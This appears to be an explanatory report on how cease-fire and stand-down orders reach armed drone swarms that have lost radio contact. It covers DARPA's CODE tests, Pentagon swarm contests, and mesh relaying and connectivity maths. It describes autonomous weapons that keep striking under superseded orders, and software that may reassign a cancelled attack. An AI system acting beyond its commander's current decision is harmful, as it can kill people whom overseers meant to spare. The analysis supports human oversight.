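# Drone swarms in communications-denied environments and how stand-down orders reach them

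## Drone teams, lost contact and the orders at stake

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves under one command. Armed forces are developing swarms that can keep working without a radio link to their commander, because they expect to lose that link in a modern war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an air force conference in September 2026 that American formations must assume they will be "jammed across the spectrum" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*).

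Because a swarm can carry on without its commander, it can also keep following orders that the commander has since changed. Governments may agree to a cease-fire, or a headquarters may learn that a building on its target list is a clinic. Someone then has to get the new decision to armed drones that may have been out of contact for half an hour, and the drones will act on the old orders until it arrives.

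### How a drone gets its orders

In *Designing for Doctrine*, an essay on swarm design, the US Air Force engineer Enloe writes that a drone system includes the aircraft, the ground control station and the communications links. A human commander sends orders from the control station, and the aircraft send back their position, fuel state and pictures.

*Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), associates command with deciding what forces should do, and control with carrying out the decision, watching the result and reporting it to the commander. This requires communication in both directions, so the messages that come back matter as much as the orders that go out. A commander who sends an order and gets no acknowledgment, a message confirming that it arrived, does not know whether anything has changed.

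Direct radio is the simplest route. Most drone links use radio waves that travel in nearly straight lines, so the link ends roughly at the horizon. Over flat ground, the range in kilometres from a ground antenna is about 4.1 times the square root of the drone's height in metres, which is around 40 kilometres for a drone at 100 metres and around 130 for one at 1,000 metres. A ridge in the way can end the link much sooner. A satellite can relay the order beyond the horizon, but it gives the enemy another link to attack. Coffey, Rousseau and Mudge (2018), in *Denied, Degraded, Disrupted*, told US commanders to expect jamming of any equipment that depends on space. Another drone can also relay the order. A drone has a lost link when none of these routes gives it a working connection to the control station.

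Distance, terrain and deliberate jamming, which drowns the signal in noise, can all break radio links. A force may also switch off its own transmitters to keep an enemy from locating them. *TACTICS* (2015), a paper on software for battlefield radio networks, lists such radio silence among the key challenges because it "implies no guaranteed data delivery".

For stand-down orders, the most useful distinction is between breaks in contact that a commander plans and those that come as a surprise. Chan, Santry and Hawkins, in *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, give the example of a drone that flies behind a mountain. Its commander knows beforehand that contact will stop, and can settle the drone's route, activities and authority to act before it disappears. An unplanned break allows no such preparation, and soldiers often do not realize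 at first that their radios have stopped getting through. Chan and colleagues add that when a break is short, the right response may be to keep working and wait for it to end. That approach is reasonable when the delayed message is a position report, but much less suitable when it is an order not to fire.

### Degraded, intermittent and denied

Military planners group bad connections under the abbreviation DDIL, for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited. When communication is denied, no messages get through. A degraded link still carries messages, but more slowly or with more errors. An intermittent link cuts out and comes back. A limited link may be steady but carries little data.

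An order to stop contains far less data than a video feed, so it may still get through a degraded or limited link that is too poor for flying a drone by camera. On an intermittent link, the order has to wait for the next contact, a period in which two drones, or a drone and the control station, can exchange messages. In Ukraine these contacts can be brief. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, described drone operators there as locked in a "cat-and-mouse game on frequency jamming", with each side exploiting momentary weaknesses.

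No single network design suits all these conditions. *Defining a Reference Architecture for Edge Systems in Highly-Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out that a system for a network under active attack needs a different design from one for patchy but fast mobile-phone coverage. Moving from one condition to another also causes problems. *White paper* (2026), a survey of civilian research that could serve defence, considers a network that guarantees delivery by a deadline and then loses the connections it needs to do so. The message must then travel by store-and-forward, in which a device holds it until a later contact and then passes it on. The message should keep its deadline through this switch, but the survey calls the switch an unsolved problem in both directions. An order to cease fire at a stated time carries such a deadline.

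A denied environment for drones is an area where an adversary or the surroundings block radio links, satellite navigation or both. The blocking is rarely even, so two drones a kilometre apart may still exchange messages when neither can reach a control station 60 kilometres away. Loss of satellite navigation leaves the radio working but makes a drone's estimate of its own position drift. Enloe notes that a drone with inertial navigation, which tracks the drone's movements from a known starting point, can still fly from place to place within a margin of error. If a commander has allowed attacks only inside a certain area, that margin makes it uncertain whether a drone near the edge is inside it.

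### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Experts disagree on how many drones make a swarm. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit agency, sets the minimum at three. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found experts who accept two and others who want at least 40. They define a swarm instead by whether the robots coordinate their actions towards a common goal. The light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones but doesn't meet this definition, because an outside computer commanded every one of them.

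A fleet of remotely piloted aircraft is not a swarm either. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping a single Predator, an older American armed drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. Ten Predators would need ten crews and ten links, and if one link broke, the other nine aircraft would not respond. One expert they interviewed called the swarm the Predator's opposite because one person would direct many machines.

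A single autonomous drone is not a swarm. Caine described small attack drones in Ukraine that use computer vision to keep heading for a target after their links are cut. Nobody can call off such a drone once it is on its own, whereas a drone in a swarm may have a neighbour that can pass on a stand-down order.

In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that robotic swarms were "not yet operational" and the technology was brittle. That description is now dated. Singsit's *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (2026) reported a live-fire demonstration with coordinated drone strikes. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into action by many vehicles at once. By November the program had advanced enough for one operator to direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's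 *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). None of these announcements explains how an operator would stop a vehicle that has lost contact.

### Forms of swarm command

In a centralized swarm, one controller receives the human's order and gives each member its instructions. GAO notes that the controller can be a ground station or one of the drones. The swarm is easy to predict and redirect while its communication links work, but if the controller fails, the whole swarm loses direction. Designers can set rules in advance for choosing a successor. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention picking the drone with the lowest tail number or the highest altitude, provided it has the equipment to lead. Succession works well when an enemy has destroyed the controller, but if the controller is only out of range, the drones that lost contact with it may appoint a second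 one. An order that reaches the first controller then goes only to the drones still in its group.

A hierarchical swarm has several squad leaders that each pass orders to their own squad. A local fault does less damage because the other squads still have their leaders. But if a leader loses its link, the commander can no longer reach its squad. Each layer also adds delay, which grows with the size of the swarm, so this structure suits small groups best.

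Decentralized swarms do not depend on a leader. In the version that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call ensemble-level control, the commander broadcasts an order to all members, and each member's software determines how to carry it out. In behavioural control, every member carries the same library of programmed behaviours, such as searching or tracking, and the commander selects one. Both versions keep operating when links fail, but the commander loses influence because a broadcast changes only the members that receive it. The rest continue to carry out the earlier instruction effectively.

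Enloe argues for this kind of independence because a swarm that needs constant data, whether from a central computer or from links among all its members, is at "considerable risk of failure" when communications degrade. Enloe would rather give each drone its own navigation and a few local rules: avoid collisions, regulate speed, and stay near the others. No drone then needs a full picture of the swarm, and losing some drones does not cripple the rest. Enloe still wants the swarm to be "controllable and re-routable mid-flight", and accepts that its execution may be less precise.

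That trade-off seems better suited to a search than to a cease-fire, because if no drone has a full picture of the swarm, none can tell which others have missed an order. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli see the same tension more generally, with more sophisticated forms of control tending to be more resilient and to leave the operator less able to intervene. Their ranking is based on a literature review, 21 interviews and one focus group rather than on measurements, and they expect real swarms to mix the forms. Still, the direction of the trade-off is hard to dispute, since a drone that can work without contact with its commander can also keep working when an order to stop doesn't reach it.

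### A cease-fire 40 minutes after launch

In a hypothetical mission, a control station launches 19 armed drones to search a long strip of land for missile launchers. The drones and the station form a network of 20 nodes, or points that can send and receive messages. The commander has authorized the swarm to attack any launcher it finds inside the strip. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had this kind of mission in mind for its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program.

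As the drones spread out, hills and jamming temporarily split them into groups that cannot reach one another, which is called a partition. Only some drones still have a communication path to the control station. Forty minutes after launch, the two governments agree to a cease-fire.

The authorization is the commander's permission to attack, limited by target, area, time or conditions that must hold. Such limits suit swarms better than detailed instructions. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones, officials asked for a flight plan for each one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box" because the drones worked out their own paths in the air. Rules of engagement are a commander's broader directions on when, where and against what a force may be used, and they can apply to many authorizations at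 once.

After launch the commander may want to change any of this, and the possible orders are easy to confuse.

| Order | What it changes | Example in the launcher search |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-down order | Ends all attacks, with or without an instruction to return | Cease fire, stay over the strip and keep watching |
| Recall to base | Where the member flies | Break off the search and come home |
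| Revocation | Cancels an authorization given earlier | You may no longer attack the launcher beside the river |
| Narrowed rules of engagement | Tightens the conditions for any attack | Attack launchers only where no house stands within 500 metres |
| Widened rules of engagement | Permits force that the old rules ruled out | You may now also attack the trucks that supply the launchers |
| New task | What the member works on | Leave the search and photograph the bridge |

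A careful commander in the cease-fire case would want to order the drones explicitly both to stop attacking and to return, because a recall alone does not forbid an attack on the way home and a stand-down order alone does not require a return. Revocation is narrower than a stand-down order because it can cancel permission to attack one launcher while leaving permission to attack the others in place.

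The consequences of a missed message also depend on the order. A drone that misses a widened rule holds its fire when it could have attacked, and one that misses a new task wastes fuel on the old one. Those are military losses, sometimes serious. A drone that misses a stand-down order, a revocation or a narrowed rule keeps following an order that its commander has replaced or cancelled, and it may kill people whom the commander has decided to spare.

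A drone may also be unable to apply narrowed rules even when they arrive. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that a simple command such as finding red things and forming a protective boundary around them works only if someone has programmed what "red thing" and "protective boundary" mean. DIU now wants software that takes plain language about "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which would spare the operator much of that work. The drone must still be able to apply the result. If it cannot recognize a house, it cannot obey a rule about houses, but every armed drone can be equipped with a command that turns attacks off.

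The cease-fire calls for a stand-down order, the simplest of the six, but two questions remain. The first is how the order reaches all 19 members when the station can contact only some of them, and how the commander learns which members have received it. The second is what the other members do in the meantime. If the last group receives the order 65 minutes after launch, its members will have flown for 25 minutes under the cease-fire without the order. Whether they attack a launcher during that time depends on what their commander and programmers settled before take-off, including whether the authorization would expire unless renewed and whether it was lawful to send the members out of contact at all.

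## DARPA's CODE program and the systems that followed

DARPA ran CODE until 2019 to develop software that lets one person command several drones and keeps the drones working together when jamming cuts them off. In its announcements, the agency describes drones continuing a simulated attack mission without their commander. It describes no trial in which the commander changed the order while the drones were out of contact. The Pentagon has since started several larger swarm projects but has published little about how an operator would stop a drone that has lost its link.

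### One commander for several aircraft

Most American military drones of the 2010s, such as the Predator, needed a large crew, including a pilot and a sensor operator in continuous control. According to DARPA's *CODE*, a summary of the program, DARPA wanted one mission commander to direct all the drones on a mission, using software that the armed services could add cheaply to aircraft they already owned.

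In CODE, each drone keeps checking its own condition and surroundings. The drones share data, negotiate assignments among themselves and recommend joint actions, which the commander approves or rejects. The commander can also change the mission whenever the link is working.

DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) gives an example of such a change. The commander circles a few drones on a screen and says "This is Group 1," then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area." The software forms a sub-team, divides the search among its members and gives their earlier tasks to the other drones. In the launcher search, a commander could send six drones to the northern end of the strip this way without plotting any routes, and the other 13 would take over the six drones' earlier tasks.

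CODE has to work over poor links, so its drones must keep their messages short. A drone that analyses its own camera pictures can send a target's type and position instead of video. The drones also plan on board, so a team can rearrange its tasks without waiting for the control station. The drones in DARPA's planned flight tests were to carry mesh radios, which can pass messages from one aircraft to the next.

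DARPA also wanted the team to cope with losses. If an enemy shoots down one drone, the others adapt, and they can recruit CODE-equipped drones from friendly forces nearby. Both abilities could complicate a stand-down order. Recalling the one drone assigned to a launcher might not cancel the attack, because the software may count that drone as lost and give its task to another. If the team recruits a twentieth drone after contact ends, a commander waiting for 19 acknowledgments could overlook it.

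### Mission rules, plays and "mission plan intent"

The commander's approval is an important safeguard in CODE, but it depends on a working link. In 2016 DARPA said that when a commander gives a spoken instruction, rules set before the mission determine whether the software carries out the resulting plan at once or waits for the commander to approve it. The same choice arises, and matters much more, when the drones make a plan on their own.

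Suppose one of the 19 drones finds a launcher while it is out of contact. If the mission rules require approval, the drone can watch the launcher but cannot attack until it regains contact, so a delay in receiving a cease-fire order does no harm. If the rules allow the team to act at once, the drone can attack under the rules of engagement it received before take-off. Whether a late cease-fire order leads to deaths would therefore depend on a setting chosen hours earlier. DARPA did not disclose in its announcements which setting the drones used for attacks in the tests.

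CODE's designers also prepared the team's tactics in advance. By 2016, DARPA and the two main contractors had selected about 20 autonomous behaviors. Jean-Charles Ledé, who managed CODE in 2016, called the concept "play-based tactics" in an announcement by DARPA (2019). A play, as in team sports, is a rehearsed pattern that gives each participant a role. In the launcher search, one drone might watch a suspected launcher from a distance while another approaches from the other side to confirm what it is. Ledé said that planners could create new tactics for each mission relatively easily. The Air Force also used plays in Golden Horde, a test of bombs that coordinate in flight.

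Plays could suit stand-down orders well. If every drone already carries a cease-fire play, the commander only has to send its name and proof that the order is genuine, which fits in a very short message. Designers could also test the play before the mission like any other. DARPA's announcements do not list the 20 behaviors, so they don't show whether one was a recall.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes drones that began a mission under a commander's supervision and "retained mission plan intent" once communications were degraded or denied. DARPA did not define the phrase, but it appears to mean that the drones kept pursuing the mission's goals while changing how they reached them.

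When operators lost communications with an earlier drone, it went back to its last programmed mission, even if conditions around it had changed. A drone programmed to fly to a certain point would go there even if a new target appeared on the way. Under CODE, a team of drones could instead share information about the new target, divide up the work again and respond.

Neither kind of drone can receive a cease-fire order while it is cut off, so both can end up following stale orders. The older drone had lost the sensor operator who would have helped find its next target, whereas a CODE team could still find and engage targets. The older drone was also easier to locate because its program fixed its route, so a commander with a new order knew roughly where to send it. A commander who knows only a CODE team's goal may have to guess where each drone has gone.

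### The tests at Yuma

DARPA tested CODE at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army range in the Arizona desert. The 2018 series lasted three weeks and combined ground and flight tests. Up to six real drones flew as a team with up to 24 computer-simulated ones, all standing in for attack aircraft. A human mission commander gave them their objectives, and they had to navigate, search, pinpoint targets and engage them while facing a simulated air defence system.

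The tests were harder than the program's earlier ones because the drones lost both communications and GPS "for extended periods", as program manager Scott Wierzbanowski put it. DARPA reported that, in scenarios without communications or GPS, the drones engaged both planned targets and "pop-up" targets that appeared during the mission.

The pop-up targets in the 2018 series reveal the most about authorization. A commander can approve a planned target by name before contact ends, but not one that nobody has found yet. If the drones engaged such targets during a complete loss of contact, they must have been working under a broader permission, such as one to attack any launcher inside the strip. In that case, the tests simulated the situation in which a late cease-fire is most dangerous. DARPA did not explain what the permission covered or whether it expired.

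CODE's final demonstration took place in February 2019. Six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew with as many as 14 virtual aircraft. The mission team tracked them on a map from an operations center beside the runway and fed in virtual targets, threats and countermeasures over four runs. Raytheon supplied the software that controlled the drones, and a network built by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory simulated the enemy. DARPA reported that the swarm achieved its objectives even when communications and GPS were unavailable.

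Mixing real and virtual aircraft let DARPA test a team of 20 or 30 without buying and flying that many. It also limits what the results can show about radio, because the performance of the virtual drones' links depended on the simulation. Only the six real aircraft had to stay in contact by radio over the desert.

### What the tests measured

In 2019, the mission team tested how well the Tigersharks could complete their objectives in poor conditions. Wierzbanowski called keeping the aircraft working together in such conditions "the most challenging aspect of this program". The demonstration succeeded by that standard, although DARPA's announcements give no count of missed targets, wrong targets or failed runs.

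A test of a stand-down order would have had to measure success differently, by whether the drones gave up objectives they could still complete. The set-up at Yuma seems well suited to such a test, partly because the targets were virtual and a late order would have hurt nobody. The team could have cut the link, let the commander cancel the attack and then allowed brief contact with one or two drones. It could then have timed how long the order took to reach the last drone and counted the simulated attacks made after the cancellation.

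DARPA did not mention a recall test in its announcements, but these are short and promotional, so the tests may have included one. The announcements establish that a team could pursue its objectives after losing contact with its commander, but they provide no evidence of how quickly that team could be recalled.

The results are harder to apply to the faster aircraft that DARPA had in mind. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those aircraft, and the engineers scaled the simulated threats to match. Faster drones also spend less time in radio range as they pass each other. If two drones with a radio range of 20 kilometres fly past each other in opposite directions at 100 kilometres an hour each, they stay in range for 12 minutes. At 1,000 kilometres an hour each, they stay in range for 72 seconds. That is still ample for a short stop order if the radios connect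 quickly, but it leaves much less time for retries.

The faster drone also travels much further while following an outdated order. In the 25 minutes before the cease-fire order reaches the last group, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 42 kilometres, and one flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers more than 400.

### After CODE

DARPA planned to hand CODE to Naval Air Systems Command, which buys and supports the US Navy's aircraft, when DARPA's part ended in 2019. The command had already built a repository of the algorithms tested during the program and a laboratory for developing them further. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at the Navy's aircraft research center, wanted the whole Defense Department to use them. If the Army was interested, the center would supply the software with a development environment and its security protocols. In 2020 General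 Atomics used the CODE software to fly one of its jet-powered Avenger drones in a team with simulated aircraft. It is unclear how much of CODE remains in the swarm software of 2026.

DARPA's Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program overlapped with CODE and ended in 2021. It aimed to use much larger groups, of up to 250 small air and ground robots, to support infantry in cities. An operator could hardly check that many acknowledgments one at a time, so software would have to show which robots had missed an order.

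The Navy had also experimented with swarms. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes one test in which about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple maneuvers, and another, called LOCUST, in which the drones' movements were choreographed. By 2026 the Pentagon was buying many kinds of drones from many companies and needed a way for one person to command them together.

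### The Orchestrator prize

The Pentagon's most prominent attempt to solve that problem is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a $100 million contest that DIU launched with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in January 2026. Companies had until January 25 to apply, and those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days. According to DroneDJ (2026), the contest has five phases, beginning with software alone and ending with live demonstrations.

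More public information is available about how the orchestrator project should handle lost contact than for most of the newer projects. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes guidance to companies that requires the software to work with intermittent connectivity. The software may eventually have to run without any connection to outside computers. It must also give operators a realistic picture of which links are available and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

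That requirement matters in a cease-fire. An operator might say "all drones, cease fire", and the software might interpret the command correctly and transmit it. If the screen then shows the whole swarm as standing down, the operator may tell headquarters that the attack is over. A display that meets DIU's requirement would show, for example, that seven drones have acknowledged the order and 12 are out of contact. Headquarters could then warn people near the strip or look for another way to reach the 12. However, the requirement does not get the order to the missing drones or limit what they may do.

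One sample command that Breaking Defense quotes from the guidance comes closer to such a limit. The software must understand an order to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking", with an exception if a threat passes a named line on the map. A vehicle that receives this order can safely keep waiting in place if contact then fails. But the sentence doesn't specify whether the vehicle should report, follow or attack a threat that crosses the line, and an operator could not clarify this without a link.

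In *Team Players*, an article in the maritime trade press, David Strachan worries about gaps like this. He expects the Orchestrator to resemble a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and points out that such models tend to fill gaps with assumptions. A small difference in wording could then change what the drones do. Strachan argues that any authority a commander delegates to the machines must be clearly stated, constrained and reversible, and that the software should never infer it. A commander can state and constrain that authority before take-off, but reversing it is harder because it requires either a link to the drone or a limit that the drone already carries.

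Some of the companies behind the software have set limits on their involvement. OpenAI's technology would translate a commander's spoken words into digital instructions but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold authority over targeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Google left the contest in February after an internal ethics review, as Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported. OpenAI's limits reduce its part in attacks, but they also mean that a stop order may pass through one company's software to be interpreted, another's to be distributed, and possibly a third's that controls the weapon. Each part can pass its own tests while the order still fails to get from the operator's microphone to the weapon, a failure that only a test of the complete chain would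 reveal.

The later phases may offer an opportunity to test a recall. Bloomberg's reporting, carried by ArcaMax, describes work on "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately on "launch to termination". The published descriptions do not make clear whether "termination" means the end of a mission or the destruction of a target, so the word is not a promise to test recalls.

The department's announcement of November 19, 2026, gave few details of the program's progress. According to Newsroom America's account of the announcement, the evaluation focused on letting operators "seamlessly task, manage and understand" vehicles from different manufacturers. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's work on unmanned systems, said that the Orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations." The department promised to publish the results when the contest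 ends.

### Swarm Forge

A second Pentagon project, Swarm Forge, began with a test using explosives on January 8, 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida. One "brain" drone led three expendable attack drones, which struck three mock tanks almost simultaneously. Accounts differ on who chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the "brain" drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

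If a person picks each target, a cease-fire can take effect at that decision, but if the leader drone picks them, the launch may be the last certain chance to cancel the attack. The strikes took only seconds, which leaves an operator almost no time to notice a mistake and send a stop order after the attack drones have started their final approach.

The Pentagon then invited companies to a larger trial in June. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* reported that each swarm had to fly at least four drones at once and complete whole missions autonomously, including finding and striking targets. In its solicitation, the Pentagon asked for decentralized control, so that losing one drone would not stop the rest, and for navigation and communication that withstand jamming. It also asked for "minimal operator intervention" while keeping the drones under "meaningful human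 command".

Those two phrases are compatible if a commander can step in rarely but effectively. Once drones lose their link, that depends on the instructions the commander has already given them. The Pentagon also wanted "in-field learning" that could adjust confidence thresholds during a mission, which makes those instructions less certain. A confidence threshold is how sure the software must be before it classifies an object as, say, a tank. A commander who authorizes attacks at one threshold may not have agreed to a lower one. DefenseScoop's account does not explain whether a drone could change its threshold while out of contact, and it mentions no requirement for a recall.

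### LUCAS and Hivemind

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, first used the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) in combat against Iran in 2026. LUCAS is a one-way attack drone, about three metres long, that American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed 136. It costs roughly $35,000 and explodes on impact.

Later that year the Pentagon chose Shield AI to turn these drones into swarms with its Hivemind software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* quotes the company's claim that Hivemind will allow the drones to "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* reports that a single human operator will control any decision to strike.

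Both statements can be true while the operator has a link. But Shield AI also promises teamwork in "communications-constrained environments", where what operator control means depends on when the operator makes the decision. If the operator must approve each strike just before it happens, a drone that has lost its link cannot attack, so jamming unintentionally acts as a stop order. If the operator approves a set of targets at launch, the drones can strike them after losing contact, even if the operator has since changed their mind. The company's published statements do not make clear which arrangement it will use.

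Operators also have fewer choices after cancelling a one-way drone's mission. CODE's Tigersharks could land on the runway they took off from, but a LUCAS drone is built to end its flight at a target, so a stand-down order needs to include somewhere else for it to go with its explosives on board. Neither of the two reports on the contract describes a procedure for this.

Shield AI planned to demonstrate the LUCAS swarm in the fall of 2026 but gave no exact date, and it is unclear whether the demonstration took place or what the result was. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on other news outlets, describes an earlier Hivemind test in Oklahoma. According to the report, a high-flying V-BAT drone passed updated tasks and coordinates to Hornet attack drones when jamming blocked their direct link to the ground. A stand-down order could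 in principle travel the same way, but the report is third-hand and does not mention a cancelled attack.

### Where the Pentagon has asked for an abort

Another 2026 contest shows that the Pentagon can write a stopping requirement into a solicitation. DIU's *Suitable Warfighting Adaptive Payloads (SWAP-USV)* offers up to $100 million for robot boats that each launch at least two drones, one of them able to strike with a payload of at least two kilograms. Where the drones are expendable munitions, DIU asks for "fail-safe mission-abort protocols". It also wants communications that let operators supervise the system directly. Some autonomous functions, such as following a ship, are desirable but optional.

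DIU says the abort protocols are meant to prevent hazards from unexploded munitions. An abort that makes a warhead safe would also help a commander who has cancelled an attack, if the order arrives. DIU's listed tests include return-to-base maneuvers and, separately, navigation under active jamming. They do not include sending an abort order to a drone whose link is jammed, which would be the closest match to the cease-fire.

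DIU has also looked for a better way to send the order. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Issues Commercial Solutions Opening for UxV Networking Tools* describes a request for a tool that broadcasts updated commands to a mixed swarm over several radio and data networks, with authentication and encryption. The commands would travel one way, which could suit a drone that keeps its transmitter off to avoid detection. But any acknowledgment would need a separate return channel.

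## Relaying through other drones while a path exists

Mesh relaying means passing a message immediately through other drones in the swarm, along a path that exists at that moment. Each transfer from one radio to the next is called a hop. In the cease-fire example, the control station may have a direct link to only three of the 19 drones, but those three can pass the order to their neighbours, and it can spread through the swarm in seconds. In an interview for *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026), Michael Bohnert of the research organization RAND compares the method to a bucket brigade at a fire, with several lines of people who can also hand buckets from one line to another.

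### How an order passes through the mesh

Each drone first has to find out which others it can reach. Its radio regularly broadcasts a short message with its identity, and every drone that receives it lists the sender as a neighbour. The simulated robots in *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* (Varadharajan, Adams and Beltrame, 2019) do this with a four-byte status message. If a robot receives nothing from a partner for a set time, it treats that partner as inactive, though it cannot tell whether the partner has crashed or only moved out of range.

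The radios can send a message along a route chosen by their software, which compares possible paths by link quality, delay and how busy each radio is, as Militarnyi's *What is a Mesh Network and Its Role in the Military* explains. Routing suits video from one drone to one operator because it leaves most of the other radios free. Flooding is simpler for an order to everyone because no radio needs to know a route. The station broadcasts the order, and each radio rebroadcasts it once, when it first receives it.

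Without limits, two neighbouring drones would keep repeating the same order to each other. To prevent this, the sender numbers each message, and drones discard copies of any message they have already handled. In a network of one sender and 19 drones, one order then causes at most 20 broadcasts, not counting retries. The sender also sets a hop limit, which each relay lowers by one, and the message stops when the limit reaches zero. The hop limit stops copies that are still circulating after a drone has cleared its record of old numbers. But if the 19 drones are flying in a single line, a limit of ten keeps the order from reaching the last nine, even though a path to them exists.

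Message numbers can also cause problems when a commander repeats an order. If the station resends the cease-fire under its old number, members that have already relayed it will discard it, and a drone that has just come back into range may not receive it from them. If the station uses a new number, members will relay the order again. The number only identifies copies, so members need a separate check that the order is genuine.

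When a relay on a chosen route fails, the radio before it stops receiving confirmations. It can then switch to another neighbour or send its neighbours a request to find a new route. Engineers call this self-healing, but it works only if another path exists. Flooding needs no repair, since each new broadcast travels over whatever links are working at the time.

### What each hop costs

Every relay has to receive the message, wait for the channel to be free and send it on. If a hop takes 50 milliseconds, six hops take 0.3 seconds. Kernbach (2011), in *Three Cases of Connectivity and Global Information Transfer in Robot Swarms*, timed messages along lines of robots, each less than three centimetres wide. Messages took about one second to pass along six robots and about two seconds along longer lines of fewer than 15. Aircraft radios are much faster, but their delay also grows with the number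 of hops.

Relaying reduces capacity because a radio generally cannot send and receive on the same channel at once. Over two hops on one channel, the relay spends half its time receiving and half sending, so the path carries at most half as much data as a single link. Over three hops it carries about a third. On longer chains, radios far enough apart can transmit at the same time, so in theory the loss levels off, but interference usually makes it worse in practice. Using several channels reduces the loss.

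Each added hop also makes a message less likely to arrive. If each hop succeeds 95 percent of the time, a message gets through six hops only about 74 percent of the time. Allowing three attempts per hop raises that to 99.9 percent but adds delay.

These losses matter much more for video than for a stand-down order. Video from Russian drones can lag further with each relay, making fast-moving targets harder to hit, according to dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km*. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) puts such a network's capacity at up to about 50 megabytes per second, or about 2 in poor conditions. Even at the lower rate, a 200-byte order takes only a ten-thousandth of a second to send over each hop. A stand-down order is therefore far more likely to fail because no path exists than because the path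 is too slow.

### When a path exists

Engineers describe a swarm at one moment as a graph, with a point for each node and a line between each pair of nodes that can exchange messages. A path is a series of these lines. *Connectivity-Preserving Swarm Teleoperation Over A Tree Network With Time-Varying Delays* (Yang, Shi and Constantinescu, 2019) defines a graph as connected if there is a path between every two nodes.

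Suppose a control station and three drones form a chain, with the station linked to drone 1, drone 1 to drone 2, and drone 2 to drone 3. If drone 1 crashes, drones 2 and 3 can still exchange messages, but orders from the station can't reach them. Adding a fourth drone with links to both drone 3 and the station turns the chain into a ring. Orders can then travel in either direction, so they can still reach all the remaining drones if any one is lost.

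Varadharajan and colleagues track how well connected a swarm is with a number called algebraic connectivity. To calculate it, they make a table *A* with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share a link and a 0 for every other pair. A second table, *D*, lists on its diagonal how many links each node has. Algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of *D* − *A*. It is positive when the swarm is connected and zero when it has split.

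| Network | Working links | Can an order reach every remaining drone? | Algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Station–1, 1–2, 2–3 | Yes | 0.59 |
| Chain without drone 1 | 2–3 | No | 0 |
| Ring | Station–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–station | Yes | 1.38 |
| Ring without drone 1 | 2–3, 3–4, 4–station | Yes | 0.59 |

If each relay drone has a 10 percent chance of failing, an order sent to drone 3 through drones 1 and 2 arrives 81 percent of the time, and one sent through drone 4 arrives 90 percent of the time. With both paths available, the order arrives about 98 percent of the time. These figures assume that the relays fail independently. If a single hill or jammer can block drones 1 and 4 together, the second path adds much less protection than calculated here.

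The graph also treats every link as two-way, which is not always true. *Agent swarms* (Kinsler, Holman and colleagues, 2023) allows for links that work better one way than the other. A drone on such a link might receive and obey a cease-fire order while its acknowledgment is lost, so the commander would wrongly count it as out of contact.

### Keeping the swarm connected

A swarm can protect its links by restricting where its members fly. In the system designed by Yang and colleagues, a human operator steers one robot and the others follow. An abrupt command could pull the first robot out of range, so the controller limits any command that would threaten a link. The robots need to stay closer together when communication is delayed, because each one has moved by the time its neighbours learn its position. In half a second, a drone moves about 14 metres at 100 kilometres an hour and about 140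 metres at 1,000 kilometres an hour.

This kind of control could interfere with a recall. If the commander orders one drone home while the others stay, software that protects links may hold it back. If the software lets a relay drone leave, its departure may cut off drones that have not yet received the order. It would be safer to recall the relays last, or at least after the drones beyond them have acknowledged the order.

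Yang and colleagues preserve a tree, a network with exactly one path between any two robots. This keeps the swarm connected while every robot works, but the swarm splits if a robot in the middle fails.

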